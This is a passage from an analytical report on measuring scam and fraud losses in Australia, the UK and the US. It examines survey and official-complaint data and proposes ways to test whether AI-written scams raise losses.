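| Australia, reports with a loss | +11% | −3% | +8% |
| UK, authorised payment fraud | +7% | +11% | +19% |
| UK, unauthorised fraud (mostly cards) | +11% | −15% | −5% |

In four of the six rows, the number of cases rose while the loss per case fell. The break-even condition predicts this pattern when attacks become cheaper, because people with less money to steal become worth targeting. AI is not necessarily the cause, because the same pattern in card fraud is much older. The average British loss from stolen card details used online or by phone fell from £300 in 2016 to £170 in 2021, before chatbots, and to £132 in 2025. Banks' extra security checks explain at least part of this decline.

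The number of scam attempts seems to have grown faster than the number of victims. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, while cases of authorised fraud rose by 7%. If both figures held for the whole country, the number of successful scams per attempt would have fallen by about a third. But BioCatch uses its own software to identify attempts, so better detection would also raise its count.

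### Who complains, and how officials count

Most scams never reach the official figures. Gallup questioned 5,173 American adults in early 2026, and 6% said they had lost money to a scammer in 2025. From their answers, Gallup estimates total losses of $68 billion, more than four times the $16 billion that people reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. According to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, the FTC received reports of $10 billion in losses for 2023 and estimated that, after adjusting for under-reporting, the total could be as high as $158.3 billion.

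The Gallup estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from $33 billion to $114 billion. It is based on the losses of roughly 300 people, a few of whom lost far more than the rest, so replacing a handful of respondents could have changed the national total by billions. Across all the scams respondents described, including those against other members of their households, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. The survey also covers a single year, so it can't show whether losses are rising.

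A small change in the share of scams that victims report can cause a large change in official figures. Victims reported about 7% of the scams in the Gallup survey to federal law enforcement. If that share rose to 8.2% and nothing else changed, complaints would rise by 17%, as much as the FBI's count rose in 2025. People who lose more are also more likely to complain. Victims reported 3% of losses under $125 to a federal body, compared with 20% of losses of $2,000 or more, so the average loss in official figures is much higher than the typical loss.

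Agencies can also change how they record complaints. In the FBI data, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by about a third. A change in how the centre sorts complaints, or in how many people give their age, seems more likely than a sudden switch by criminals to older people.

A few very large losses can dominate a total. About 6% of the Americans aged 60 and over who complained in 2025 had lost more than $100,000 each, and together they lost at least $1.2 billion. An error in a large entry can therefore distort the total. The FBI's table of losses by state gives Oregon $193 million in total, but its cryptocurrency table gives Oregon $546 million. The two figures can't both be right, because cryptocurrency losses are part of the total. Analysts may have corrected a very large claim in one table but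 not the other.

More than half of American losses involve cryptocurrency, whose changing price affects the totals. If a victim hands over coins he already owned, the recorded loss depends on that day's price, so the same theft counts twice as much after the price doubles. Rising prices also make a fake cryptocurrency fund easier to believe in. Counting victims avoids the pricing problem. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so higher prices can't fully explain that year's increase. The $1.4 billion in losses to "recovery" scams, which promise to get stolen money back, may also double-count what victims lost in the original scam.

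None of the three series includes the burden of defending against scams. Interviews with victims for the Gallup survey suggest that many become wary of online shopping and unfamiliar businesses. One woman would no longer buy her daughter's birthday present from a legitimate marketplace. Honest sellers bear part of this burden through lost sales.

### Data that would isolate the effect of AI

The national series don't record how criminals made their messages, so they can't be used to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed after 2022. Four other kinds of data would be better for this.

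By linking their records, email providers and banks could compare the yield of AI-written and human-written scam emails sent to similar people in the same month. Providers can estimate which emails AI wrote, as the Barracuda researchers did, and banks have records of which customers later lost money. A higher yield from the AI-written emails would be direct evidence that AI persuades better. If only the number of attacks differed, AI would mainly be making them cheaper to produce.

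Criminals who wrote poor Finnish or Japanese before 2022 gained more from language models than those who already wrote good English, which creates a natural experiment. If AI drives losses, scams in Finnish and Japanese should have grown faster than scams in English since 2022, after allowing for how fast each country's losses were already growing.

Records seized from scam compounds could show how many targets each worker handled and how much money each brought in, before and after the compound adopted AI. This would measure the productivity gain in the part of the business where the largest losses occur.

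Finally, governments could ask the same survey questions every year about attempts, losses and refunds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of victims from 6% to 7%, the survey would need about 13,000 adults a year, more than twice Gallup's sample. Estimating the change in total losses would take far more people, because a small number of victims lose much of the money.
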